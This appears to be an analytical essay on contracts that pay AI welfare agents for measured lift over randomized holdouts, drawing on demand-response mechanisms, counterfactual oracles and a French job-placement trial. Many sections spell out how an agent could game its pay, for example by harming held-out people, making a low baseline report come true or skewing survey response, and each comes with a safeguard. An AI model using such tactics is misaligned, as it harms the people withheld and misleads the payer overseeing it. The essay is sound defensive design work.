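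Attrition, meaning people who stop answering, is a bigger danger. Suppose an agent has no effect, but the unhappiest tenth of its clients never return the questionnaire. The average of the rest is 3.9 points higher than the average of the whole group, so the agent earns more than it would for the true lift in the running example. It could cause this simply by reminding only contented clients about the survey.

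The payer should therefore compare response rates between the groups. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of participants, with no sign of a difference between groups. Menzel and colleagues lost 35% of the people offered the chatbot and 31% of the others within a week, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6.

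To find the worst case for a gap like that, a payer can discard the highest scores from the group with more answers until the response rates match, then start over and discard the lowest scores instead. In the running example, this would move the lift by about 5 points in each direction. Zhao and colleagues instead used statistical corrections, which gave similar results to their main analysis. Such corrections assume that people who dropped out would have answered like similar people who stayed. That may be reasonable in an academic study, but an agent that gains from selective dropout has a reason to make it false. A payer would do better to track down a random sample of the missing people in both groups and ask them directly.

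The measurement also has to be the same for everyone. In the breakup trial, the app showed people in the chatbot group their starting distress as a "recovery score" and passed their questionnaire answers to the chatbot. This makes sense for treatment, but if the chatbot's pay depended on the same questionnaire, it could target those answers. The payer should keep the scoring questionnaire away from the agent and send it to all eligible people under the payer's own name.

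A harder problem is that people know which group they are in. People on a waiting list may feel disappointed, and people given a new app may feel they ought to report some benefit. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Luettgau and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the control group a chatbot too, but that doesn't work for a payer who wants to compare having the agent with having no agent.

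Finally, the payer should check that the agent was withheld. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and looked for new conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, including ones on other devices. Even so, only 81% of those who finished the two-week break had complied fully. If a fifth of the held-out people in the running example used the agent as much as its clients do, the measured lift would fall from 3 points to 2.4.

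### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed random withholding to keep an AI from manipulating people. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore have a reason to give self-fulfilling answers, and a very capable one might use its answers to persuade people to give it more power.

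Under their design, the oracle gives its answer and a random draw decides whether anybody will see it. Usually people do, but the oracle's episode (the period over which it earns reward) ends first, with a reward of zero. On rare occasions, which the paper calls erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If the outcome is F and the answer is o, the reward is

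I × −(F − o)²,

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. On average, the squared error is smallest when o equals the expected value of F, so the best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads it. The answer can't change that outcome, because nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from the rounds in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error in those rounds fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because publication changed the profits. An oracle scored on published predictions would have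 done best by predicting 10.5 for that company, since publishing that number would make the profit 10.5.

A holdout also withholds the AI at random to learn what happens without it, but the incentives are very different. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when people don't see its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them when they do, or from the companies doing well or badly. The welfare agent is paid for the gap between the two groups, so it gains when held-out people do badly.

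An erasure withholds the answer from everyone, so the outcome corresponds to no-agent welfare, Y0*. A holdout measures only comparison welfare, Y0, because the agent goes on serving the neighbors of the people it is withheld from. To copy the oracle more closely, a payer would have to switch the agent off for whole towns at a time, which would leave far fewer units to compare.

The oracle design depends on conditions that also matter for holdouts. The automated scorer must be impossible to manipulate, just as the questionnaire must be out of the agent's reach. The oracle must also seek reward only within the current episode. In the discussion below *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, one reader objected that an oracle that planned further ahead could give a manipulative answer every time and wait for somebody to read it. The reply was that the designers choose the reward and can limit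 it to one episode. A welfare agent is harder to limit in this way because the payer wants it to plan for its clients over months.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A payer would make a similar mistake by giving held-out people another copy of the agent to make up for withholding the first. The holdout would then measure the difference between the two copies' effects, which should be close to zero however much good the agent does.

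## Testing the agent's own baseline report by random withholding

A holdout measures how people without the agent fare on average, but the agent may have more information about individual clients. For example, it may have read messages showing that one has a job offer and another is about to lose her apartment. A baseline built from cruder data can be expensive. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (Zhou, Balandat and colleagues, 2017) used data on Californian households to show that demand response companies were paid for "virtual reductions", which came from errors in CAISO's ten-day baseline rather than from anyone using less electricity.

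An agent asked to report its own baseline earns more if it reports a low one. The payer can still use the report if it sometimes checks whether the report is accurate. The agent first reports a baseline, r. The payer then withholds the agent from each person with probability p and charges the agent a penalty if the welfare of those people differs from r. For everyone else, the payer pays for Y1 − r.

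The withholding has to be random. If the payer always deployed the agent, nobody would find out whether r was right. Decision markets, where people forecast the result of each option before somebody chooses one, have the same problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* explains that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, honest forecasting isn't always the best strategy, whatever formula scores the forecasts. The remedy is to choose at random and give every option some chance of being chosen.

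Unlike the counterfactual oracle, a welfare agent also needs a penalty, because it gains from a low report whenever the payer deploys it.

### A mechanism for electricity customers

Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, designed a test like this for electricity. In their model, each customer has a fixed amount of electricity it would normally use, which is its true baseline. Every kilowatt-hour (kWh) up to that amount is worth the same to it. The company running the program knows neither figure, so it proceeds as follows:

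1. Before an event, each customer reports its baseline and what a kWh is worth to it.
2. The company sorts customers into groups, each able to deliver the reduction the grid needs, and draws a group at random. It calls on the members who report the lowest values, taking just enough of them to meet the target.
3. Customers it calls earn a reward for each kWh they use below their reported baseline. The reward price depends on other customers' reports. It is the highest value reported among those the company would have called if this customer were absent, minus the retail price of electricity.
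4. Customers it doesn't call pay a penalty for each kWh they use below their reported baseline. The penalty price is at least the retail price.

Reporting the true baseline is a dominant strategy under these rules: it is a customer's best choice whatever the others report. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kWh and the reward is $1.15. A customer that overstates its baseline by 1 kWh earns an extra $1.15 if the company calls it. If it isn't called, it must either pay the penalty or use a kWh it doesn't want, and the cheaper option costs 15 cents. Overstating therefore loses money on average if the chance of a call is below 0.15/(0.15 + 1.15), or 11.5%. Understating only gives up part of the reward.

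The customer also has no reason to lie about how much it values electricity, because its answer affects whether the company calls it but not the price it gets. Overstating the value may make it miss profitable calls, and understating it brings extra calls that pay too little to be worth answering. Asking for values lets the company offer lower rewards, which cuts the cost of a reduction from $1.51 to $0.84 per kWh in the paper's example. A welfare payer sets its own rate, so it needs only the baseline report.

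The proof assumes that customers know exactly how much they would use and don't know how the company sorts them into groups. Calls must also be rare. If the probability of a call is above the threshold, customers do best to report the highest baseline they can. Requiring rare calls is a problem for a welfare payer, because a call corresponds to deploying the agent. In the example, the company checks at least seven customers for each one it pays. A payer that withholds the agent from 10% of people checks only one person for every nine it pays for, so it needs a much larger penalty.

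### Two simpler contracts

Customers may not know what a kWh is worth to them. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, therefore asked only for the baseline. They also let consumption vary unpredictably, for instance with the weather, and made the penalty grow with the square of the error in either direction. Customers then overstate their baselines, on average by

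(d + λ) × reward price × c/(1 − c),

where c is the probability of a call. A steeper penalty makes λ smaller, while d measures how readily the customer's consumption responds to price. In a numerical example with a 10% chance of a call, the overstatement was only 2–3% of normal use.

The λ part of this formula is the gap between the report and what an uncalled customer really uses, and the company can shrink it by making the penalty steeper. The d part is extra electricity that the customer uses to bring its consumption closer to its inflated report. Making the penalty steeper doesn't eliminate this part, but calling the customer less often reduces it.

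The contract in *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) eliminates the first part. The customer reports its baseline and the level it would cut back to. If the company doesn't call on the customer to cut back, the customer pays the retail price on its reported baseline or its actual use, whichever is greater. If the company does, the customer earns a reward for using less than the baseline and pays a penalty for missing the level it promised.

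In the paper's example, a customer would normally use 8 kWh. With a 10% chance of a call, its best report is about 8.7 kWh, an overstatement of 8% by the paper's formula (the text gives 11%). If it isn't called, it also uses 8.7 kWh, because it has to pay for that much anyway, so its report matches its use even though the baseline is too high. The best report approaches 8 kWh as the chance of a call approaches zero, and is the maximum of 16 kWh when the chance is above 46%.

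The evidence for all three designs consists of proofs and simulations that assume customers maximize their profit. Vuelvas and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary customers don't make decisions that way. An AI agent trained on its payoff might behave more like the customers in these models, which would make both the honest reporting and the manipulation they predict more relevant.

### How large a penalty a welfare agent needs

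Suppose the payer pays 1 point for each point of lift and withholds the agent with probability p = 0.1. Lowering the report by a point then earns the agent 0.9 points on average. With a quadratic penalty of weight k, its expected payoff for a person whose welfare it can predict exactly is

0.9 × (Y1 − r) − 0.1 × k × (Y0 − r)².

This is highest when the report is too low by 0.9/(0.2k) points, which is 4.5 points at k = 1 and 0.45 points at k = 10. A quadratic penalty always leaves some understatement, because the penalty for very small errors is almost zero.

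A linear penalty, k × |Y0 − r|, rises by k for every point of error. Understating the baseline by a point costs the agent 0.1k on average and gains it 0.9, so reporting truthfully is best when k exceeds 9. If k is below 9, the agent should report the lowest number the contract allows.

This result depends on the agent knowing the outcome exactly. If it doesn't, some of its reports will be too high by chance, so lowering a report reduces the expected penalty for overshooting as well as raising the payment. The best report is the number that the outcome falls below with probability (1 − 9/k)/2. At k = 18, that is the 25th percentile, which is 13.5 points below the average for individual scores with a standard deviation of 20, but only 0.4 points below for the average of 1,000 withheld people. The table shows the effect in the running example, where the true baseline is 60 and the true lift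 is 3.

| Penalty | What the agent is predicting | Best report | Credited lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, k = 1 | Any outcome | 55.5 | 7.5 |
| Quadratic, k = 10 | Any outcome | 59.55 | 3.45 |
| Linear, k below 9 | An outcome it knows exactly | 0 | 63 |
| Linear, k = 18 | An outcome it knows exactly | 60 | 3 |
| Linear, k = 18 | One person's score | 46.5 | 16.5 |
| Linear, k = 18 | The average of 1,000 people | 59.6 | 3.4 |

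The payer should therefore score group averages and multiply the penalty by the number of people withheld. This also helps under a quadratic penalty, where uncertainty doesn't lower the best report but makes an honest agent's penalty much larger. At k = 10, an agent that reported 60 for everyone would lose 4,000 points per withheld person if the payer scored individuals, and 4 points if it scored the average of 1,000 people. Scoring averages wastes some of what the agent knows about each client. The payer can recover part of that information by asking for separate reports on groups such as employed and unemployed people, as long as the payer defines the groups and each is large.

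Even with group averages, an honest agent can lose money to sampling error. With 1,000 people withheld, a linear penalty at k = 18 and a rate of $10 a point, this would cost it about $91,000, a third of the $270,000 it earns for a 3-point lift. Muthirayan and colleagues' 2019 design addresses this by not penalizing small errors, but customers can then inflate their reports by up to the width of the penalty-free band. A welfare payer could instead pay the agent a fixed fee equal to an honest agent's expected penalty. Because the fee doesn't depend on the report, it doesn't change which report earns the agent the most.

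Withholding the agent from fewer people requires a harsher penalty. Under a linear penalty, the agent reports truthfully only if k exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 10% and 99 when p is 1%. The random choice that *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) recommends has a similar drawback. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that if the less promising options have only a small chance of being chosen, rewards vary widely and the decision maker's worst-case losses are large.

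The payer could also remove the agent's reason to understate its baseline. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a weather forecaster related to the owner of a banquet hall, who gains if the mayor expects rain and moves a ceremony indoors. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster stands to gain, she can adjust the forecaster's pay to offset that gain, so that an honest forecast pays best.

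A welfare payer does know what the agent gains from a low report. On top of the quadratic penalty, it can charge the agent 9 points for every point by which a withheld person's welfare exceeds the report, and pay it 9 points for every point by which welfare falls short. The expected payoff becomes

0.9 × (Y1 − Y0) − 0.1 × k × (Y0 − r)².

The best report is now exactly Y0, however small k is. But the first term is the payment from an ordinary holdout, so if the agent lowers a withheld person's welfare by a point and lowers its report to match, it gains as much as it would under that holdout.

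### A low report can come true

The original penalty doesn't solve this problem either. In the proof by Muthirayan and colleagues, a customer that overstates its baseline can either pay the penalty or use enough extra electricity to make the false report true, so only the smaller of these two costs deters it. In the example, using an unwanted kWh costs 15 cents, so raising the penalty to $10 would add no deterrence. The mechanism works because electricity costs money and calls are rare.

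An AI agent could avoid the penalty for understating the baseline by harming withheld people until their welfare matches its report. With p = 0.1, this is profitable whenever lowering a withheld person's welfare by one point costs the agent less than 9 points of pay, however large k is, and it may cost nothing. If the agent reports 50 instead of 60 and then lowers the welfare of the 1,000 withheld people to 50, its report looks accurate to the payer and it pays no penalty. Its credited lift rises from 3 points to 13. At $10 a point, its payment for the other 9,000 people rises from $270,000 to $1.17 million.

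Research on self-fulfilling forecasts has found related problems. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that scoring rules which normally reward honesty can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a modest standard, that a report should match what the expert believes after making it. They found that for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to this standard as desired if the expert's influence is limited, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a report that met the standard wouldn't protect withheld people, because an agent could meet it by reporting 50 and knowing it will bring them down to 50.

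Another approach is to make the harm unprofitable. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied scoring rules that never reward forecasters for acting against the payer's interests. For a welfare agent, the payer could keep the linear penalty and add a bonus of 9 points for each point of a withheld person's welfare. Harming that person would then lose the agent as much as it gained from the lower report. But with an honest report, the bonus also cancels the baseline, so the expected payoff (before any penalty for chance errors) is 0.9 × Y1, and the payer is again paying for the level of welfare. The payer can subtract a constant to make the contract affordable, but if that constant is based on the welfare of the people it withholds the agent from, the agent again has a reason to harm them.

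## Stopping the agent from affecting the people in the holdout

A contract with an ordinary holdout pays the agent more when held-out people do badly. So does a contract that tests the agent's own baseline report, because the agent can make a low report come true. In both cases, the agent's incentive to harm held-out people gets stronger as the holdout gets smaller.

### What one held-out person is worth

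Suppose N people are eligible and the payer holds out a share h of them. The payer credits the agent with the measured lift for each of the (1 − h)N people it serves. If one held-out person loses a point, the average of the hN people in the holdout falls by 1/(hN). Multiplying this by the number served gives the agent's leverage:

(1 − h)N × 1/(hN) = (1 − h)/h.

Leverage is therefore 9 with a 10% holdout and 99 with a 1% holdout, while a client who gains a point adds 1 point of credit in either case. At $10 a point, lowering one held-out person's score by 20 points would earn $1,800 with a 10% holdout and $19,800 with a 1% holdout. Paying for average instead of total lift would shrink these sums, but a held-out person's point would still be worth 9 or 99 times as much as a client's.

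A small holdout deprives fewer people of help, but it also lets the agent inflate the measured lift by harming fewer people. If 10,000 people are eligible, the agent could add a point to the lift by lowering the score of everyone in the holdout by a point, which would mean harming 1,000 people with a 10% holdout but only 100 with a 1% holdout. Holding out half of those eligible would reduce leverage to 1, but it would withhold the agent from 5,000 people.

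### How the agent can affect people it doesn't serve

The crudest interference is direct harm to people in the holdout. An agent could send a complaint to someone's landlord, or tie up the helpline she relies on. A payer who logs all of the agent's messages and payments has a good chance of catching this.

Competition for scarce goods, such as jobs, medical appointments or a caseworker's attention, is harder to catch because it results from the agent doing its job. Suppose the agent gets a client a job worth 10 points that would otherwise have gone to someone in the holdout. The two people are no better off in total, but with a 10% holdout, the agent earns 10 points for the client's gain and 90 for the other person's loss. If the person who loses the job is equally likely to be anyone eligible, the agent still earns 10 points on average, because losses spread evenly over both groups lower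 both averages equally and leave the difference unchanged. An agent that keeps its clients from competing with each other would push more of the losses onto everyone else, including the holdout.

The agent can also affect held-out people through shared contacts. If it advises a client to ask her mother for more help with childcare, the mother may have less time for the client's brother, who is in the holdout.

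People in the holdout may resent that others got something they didn't, even if the agent does nothing to provoke them. Their unhappiness would widen the welfare gap between them and the agent's clients, and the payer would credit the agent for the difference. The agent could also add to the resentment by encouraging clients to tell their friends how well things are going.

Some effects help the holdout instead, as vaccination can help unvaccinated neighbors. For example, a client might tell a friend in the holdout about a rent subsidy the agent found. With a 10% holdout, every point the friend gains lowers the agent's credit by 9 points, so the agent would earn more by telling clients to keep its advice to themselves.

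### Job-placement help in France

The best evidence on competition comes from a job-search program in France. Private agencies gave intensive counseling to people under 30 who had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested whether the counseling made it harder for other job seekers to find work.

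They sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible job seekers who would be offered the program: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. Job seekers in the 0% areas were pure controls, whose outcomes show how job seekers would have fared without the program.

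The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. The table shows how many of them, after eight months, had a job that was permanent or lasted at least six months. All figures are in percentage points. In the last column, the first three figures come from the paper and the other two from subtraction.

| Job seekers | Gain of people offered the program over others in their area | Loss of those others, compared with areas without the program | Gain of people offered the program, compared with areas without it |
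|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Men | 3.7 | 4.3 | −0.6 |
| Women | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Weak labor markets | 6.6 | 7.7 | −1.1 |
| Other labor markets | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An ordinary holdout would measure a gain of 2.5 points, but only 0.3 points of that is true lift. More than four-fifths of the apparent gain arose because people without the program did worse.

These estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from no displacement to complete displacement. Crépon and colleagues did not expect the difference between men and women and have no solid explanation for it. They could not show that displacement rose with the share of eligible graduates offered the program. These graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered the program from 25% to 75% changed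 the share of all young job seekers offered it by less than 10 percentage points. They also had no data on job seekers who weren't eligible, some of whom may have lost jobs to the program's clients.

The measured gain was more than four times as large in weak labor markets as elsewhere. The weak-market group was people in areas with above-average unemployment who entered the study between April and July 2008, as the recession approached. This result fits their model, in which firms don't create enough new jobs to absorb the extra searching, especially when demand is low, so counseling mainly helps its clients get jobs that other job seekers would have taken. The program probably did the least good in weak markets, despite the larger measured gain.

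Only 43% of the unemployed people offered the program took part, and those who declined faced the same competition as everyone else. For every 1,000 participants, the researchers estimate that 36 found lasting jobs because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 other eligible people in the same areas missed out on jobs because of it. They caution against reading much into the net loss, since the margin of error easily includes zero. But comparing people only within the same areas would have put the program's gain at 57 jobs. After a year, people offered the program no longer had an advantage.

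Results from other studies differ on how common displacement is. Crépon and colleagues cite research on a British youth program and on an online labor marketplace that found little sign of it, and a Danish study that found hints of a large effect.

### Why removing the motive is not enough

The French agencies had no reason to want displacement. The government paid them 25% of their fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person found a job lasting at least six months and 35% if the person was still employed six months later. They earned nothing when an untreated job seeker stayed unemployed. They also received only the names of people selected for the program, so they had no list of the controls.

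In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an agent only on effects of its actions that don't pass through whatever the designer wants to protect. This removes the agent's incentive to manipulate it deliberately, but they note that the agent may still systematically affect it as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to be bad, and side effects on the holdout are likely to be bad if clients and held-out people compete for jobs.

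In a simple version, the developer trains the agent only on its clients' scores, while the payer still pays the company for lift. If the agent can't choose its clients, leaving out the baseline doesn't make training less effective, and the agent isn't rewarded when a held-out person does worse. But the agent would still compete for jobs as hard as before, and if the company keeps whichever version of the agent earns the most, that selection will bring back the incentive to make held-out people worse off.

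### Withholding the agent from whole clusters

Competition distorts the baseline less if the payer keeps clients and held-out people apart. The payer can do this by dividing eligible people into clusters, such as towns or schools, and randomly choosing some clusters to go entirely without the agent. It then compares average scores in the clusters with and without the agent. If people affect each other only within clusters, an assumption statisticians call partial interference, the clusters without the agent show no-agent welfare, Y0*.

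This costs precision because people in the same town tend to have similar scores. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between clusters. If each cluster has m people, the variance of the measured lift is larger than in an ordinary holdout by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the standard error is larger by its square root.

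Suppose the 10,000 people in the running example live in 100 towns of 100 people each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the standard error is 2.4 times as large as it would be if the same number of people were drawn individually. If the payer holds out 10 towns, the smallest lift it can reliably detect is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 with individual draws. To detect the 3-point lift, it would have to hold out about 30 towns. Larger clusters increase the standard error further. With 10 towns of 1,000 people each, it would be 2.9 points even if the payer held out five towns.

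But with smaller clusters, more of the interference crosses cluster borders. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, so local employment areas were reasonable clusters. Any competition across their borders would have hurt the pure controls too, causing the researchers to underestimate displacement. An agent that applies for remote jobs could displace people in any town, and society-wide adoption would affect every cluster.

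The agent still gains when the held-out towns do badly. With 30 of 100 towns held out, its leverage is 70/30, or about 2.3. But it has no clients in those towns and probably has less influence there.

### Varying the share of people served

If the agent serves everyone in its towns, the payer can't tell whether it would harm people it doesn't serve. A two-stage design like the French one can. Hudgens and Halloran set out the theory in 2008, and Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, worked out how the choice of shares affects precision. A payer would proceed as follows:

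1. Draw some clusters to go without the agent, as pure controls, and assign each of the others a share of people to be served.
2. Within each of those other clusters, draw the individuals who get the agent.
3. Compare held-out people in the agent's clusters with people in the pure-control clusters. The difference is the interference.
4. Base the payment on the pure-control clusters.

The table assumes 30 pure-control towns and 70 towns where the agent serves 90 of the 100 people, with ρ again at 0.05.

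| Comparison | What it measures | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and held-out people in the same towns | Lift including interference | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Held-out people and pure controls | Interference | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Clients and pure controls | True lift | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Everyone in the agent's towns and pure controls | Overall effect | 1.1 | 3.0 |

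The overall effect is the best basis for payment. The payer multiplies it by the number of people in the agent's towns, whether or not the agent serves them. The agent then loses a point of credit for each point a held-out person in those towns loses, and gains credit if a client's tip helps a held-out friend. Subtracting the 48 people displaced in France from the 36 who found jobs is the same kind of calculation. With a 3-point lift and no interference, the payment would be $189,000 with a standard error of $75,000, compared with $270,000 and a standard error of $60,000 when 1,000 people were drawn individually.

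Baird and colleagues show that varying the share of people treated across groups makes it possible to measure how interference changes with that share, but makes the average effect harder to detect. A payer who only needs to know whether interference exists should use zero and one other share. The French experiment used five shares and still could not establish whether displacement grew with the share treated.

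*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that randomizing in two stages isn't strictly necessary. A simple random draw that gives every possible assignment some chance will leave some people with many treated neighbors and others with few. This could work for households, since a 10% holdout would leave both partners without the agent in about 1% of couples. It wouldn't work for towns of 100 people, where the share served would nearly always be between 84% and 96%.

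### Hiding who is in the holdout

An agent can't target the people in the holdout if it doesn't know who they are. Whoever keeps the list can give the agent only its clients' names, as was done in France. This doesn't reduce precision, but how well it protects the holdout depends on how many other people look as if they could be in it.

If the agent harms a random non-client by a point, its expected gain is the number of people served divided by the number of non-clients it can't tell apart from the holdout. Suppose the 10,000 people in the running example live in a city of 100,000, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The 1,000 held-out people are hidden among 91,000 non-clients, so the expected gain is about 0.1 points. But if the agent knows that the contract covers every unemployed graduate in the city, any unemployed graduate who isn't its client must be in the holdout, and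 its leverage is 9 again.

Secretly scoring only some of the held-out people doesn't help. If the payer scores 360 of the 1,000, each of them is worth 25 points instead of 9, but the agent has only a 36% chance of picking a scored person, so its expected gain is still 9 points.

Hiding the list also doesn't prevent effects that don't depend on who is in the holdout, such as competition for jobs. An agent that made every non-client one point worse off would still add 9,000 points to its credit. Held-out people might feel less resentment if they had never heard of the agent, but they probably will hear of it once their neighbors use it.

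### Limiting what one person can contribute

The payer can also limit how much any one person affects the average. It could compare people's changes since the questionnaire before the draw, counting any rise or fall of more than 20 points as 20. With a 10% holdout, an agent that lowered one held-out person's score from 60 to 0 would gain 540 points of credit without the limit and at most 180 with it.

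The limit should apply to clients too, or the two averages would no longer be comparable. It would then leave out some of the agent's best work, such as preventing an eviction that would have lowered someone's score by 40 points. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, about a fifth of people would reach the limit by chance. The measured lift would fall from 3 points to about 2.4 and the standard error would fall by 17%, so the lift would be only slightly harder to detect. But the payer would have to raise the rate to pay the same amount.

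A limit helps against severe harm to a few people. It does nothing if the agent takes a point from everyone in the holdout.

### Signs of trouble

Before each payment, the payer should look for these patterns:

- Held-out people score below the pure controls. In the two-stage example above, chance would produce a gap of more than 2.5 points in either direction only 5% of the time.
- Held-out people do worse where the agent serves a larger share of their town, or when they have more contact with its clients.
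- The measured lift grows while clients' own scores stay flat. A recession could also cause this, but then the pure controls would decline as well.
- The measured lift is largest where jobs or appointments are scarcest, as in France's weak labor markets.
- Scores in the holdout drop soon after the company updates the agent.

The usual formulas for standard errors can be unreliable with only a few clusters. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) offers a test that doesn't depend on them. The payer randomly samples people without the agent from every town and computes the gap between the agent's towns and the pure-control towns. Then it shuffles the labels "agent" and "no agent" among the towns many times and recomputes the gap each time. If the agent's presence makes no difference to anyone it doesn't serve, the labels are arbitrary, and the real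 gap should look like the shuffled ones. With three towns of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even the strongest possible result would arise by chance 5% of the time.

A variant tests whether the agent's presence lowers anyone's score by more than a set number of points, which suits a contract that allows slight interference. A positive result means at least one person's score fell by more than the limit, even if the average drop is small. In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, Liu and colleagues found that conventional regression could produce too many positive results.

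Failing to detect harm to the holdout is weak evidence that there was none. With 30 pure-control towns, the payer would usually miss a 2-point drop among held-out people. If it based payment on the difference between clients and held-out people in the same towns, that drop would add $126,000 to the bill.

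## What withholding costs and when it is acceptable

A larger holdout measures the lift more precisely and gives the agent less to gain from harming any one person in it, but it also leaves more people without help. The welfare it withholds in each period is

h × N × lift,

where h is the share held out and N is the number of people eligible. In the running example, a 10% holdout withholds 0.1 × 10,000 × 3 = 3,000 person-points, where a person-point is one point of welfare for one person. At the payer's own rate of $10 a point, that is $30,000 a period.

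### The best size

A payer can weigh this loss against the value of precision by choosing the h that minimizes

h × N × lift + k × V.

Here V is the variance of the measured lift (the square of its standard error), and k is the number of person-points the payer would give up to reduce V by 1. When the holdout is small, nearly all the error comes from the holdout's average, so V is about σ²/(hN), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The total is then lowest when

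people held out = σ × √(k/lift).

Few payers will know their k, but they can check a proposed holdout size by working out the k that would make it the best choice. Holding out 1,000 people is best if k is 7,500. At that k, doubling the holdout would cut V from 0.44 to 0.25, which is worth about 1,500 person-points, but it would withhold another 3,000 person-points. A payer who would give up less than 1,500 person-points for that reduction in V should hold out fewer than 1,000 people.

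The best holdout size shrinks as the agent helps more. If the lift were 12 points instead of 3, the best size would fall by half. Adjusting for earlier scores would reduce both the standard error and the best size by 29%.

The formula doesn't include N, the number of people eligible, so whether the holdout should grow with N depends on k. The table starts from a holdout of 1,000 out of 10,000 people.

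| If k | 10,000 eligible | 100,000 eligible | 1 million eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Grows with N | 1,000 (10%) | 3,200 (3.2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Grows with N² | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) |

k stays fixed if the stakes don't depend on how many people the agent serves, for example if the payer offers a flat bonus for a proven lift. It grows with N² if the payer worries about the variance of the total bill. With a 10% holdout, a one-point error in the lift changes the bill by $90,000 when 10,000 people are eligible and by $9 million when a million are.

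The middle case applies when the payer uses the result to make a decision for everyone, such as whether to renew the contract, because the loss from a mistake is then proportional to N. *Test &amp; Roll* (2018) analyzes companies that test options on some customers and then give the winner to the rest. The most profitable test size grows with the square root of the number of customers and is often much smaller than conventional statistical methods would require. A small test can be enough because it usually finds the better option unless the options are similar, in which case choosing the wrong one loses little profit. The middle case probably also applies to a large payer with a long contract, since errors in its bills partly cancel out over the years.

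The formula counts only chance errors and leaves out leverage, which rises as holdouts shrink. With 0.1% held out, the agent would earn 999 points if one held-out person lost one point. Unless the payer can protect the holdout in other ways, it should set a minimum holdout share, whatever the formula gives.

### Withholding help that is known to work

Medical researchers usually justify randomizing treatments by appealing to equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* traces the idea to Charles Fried, whose version required the individual investigator to be indifferent between the treatments. According to *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?*, Benjamin Freedman objected in 1987 that investigators are rarely indifferent, so this rule would prevent most trials. He proposed clinical equipoise instead,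 which requires honest disagreement within the expert community, so a doctor who prefers one treatment can still take part.

A payer could withhold most AI agents today under Freedman's standard. Some chatbot trials have found benefits and others have found no lasting ones, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether a new agent will help.

A holdout becomes harder to justify once it has shown that the agent helps. *Evidence-based uncertainty* argues that randomly assigning patients becomes ethically problematic once researchers have established that one treatment is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* cites Nicolas Fillion's requirement that a trial be able to disturb the equipoise it started from, meaning experts' uncertainty about which treatment is better. A permanent holdout fails both tests, because experts already agree that the agent helps, and the payer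 isn't trying to change their minds but only to keep the agent honest about its results.

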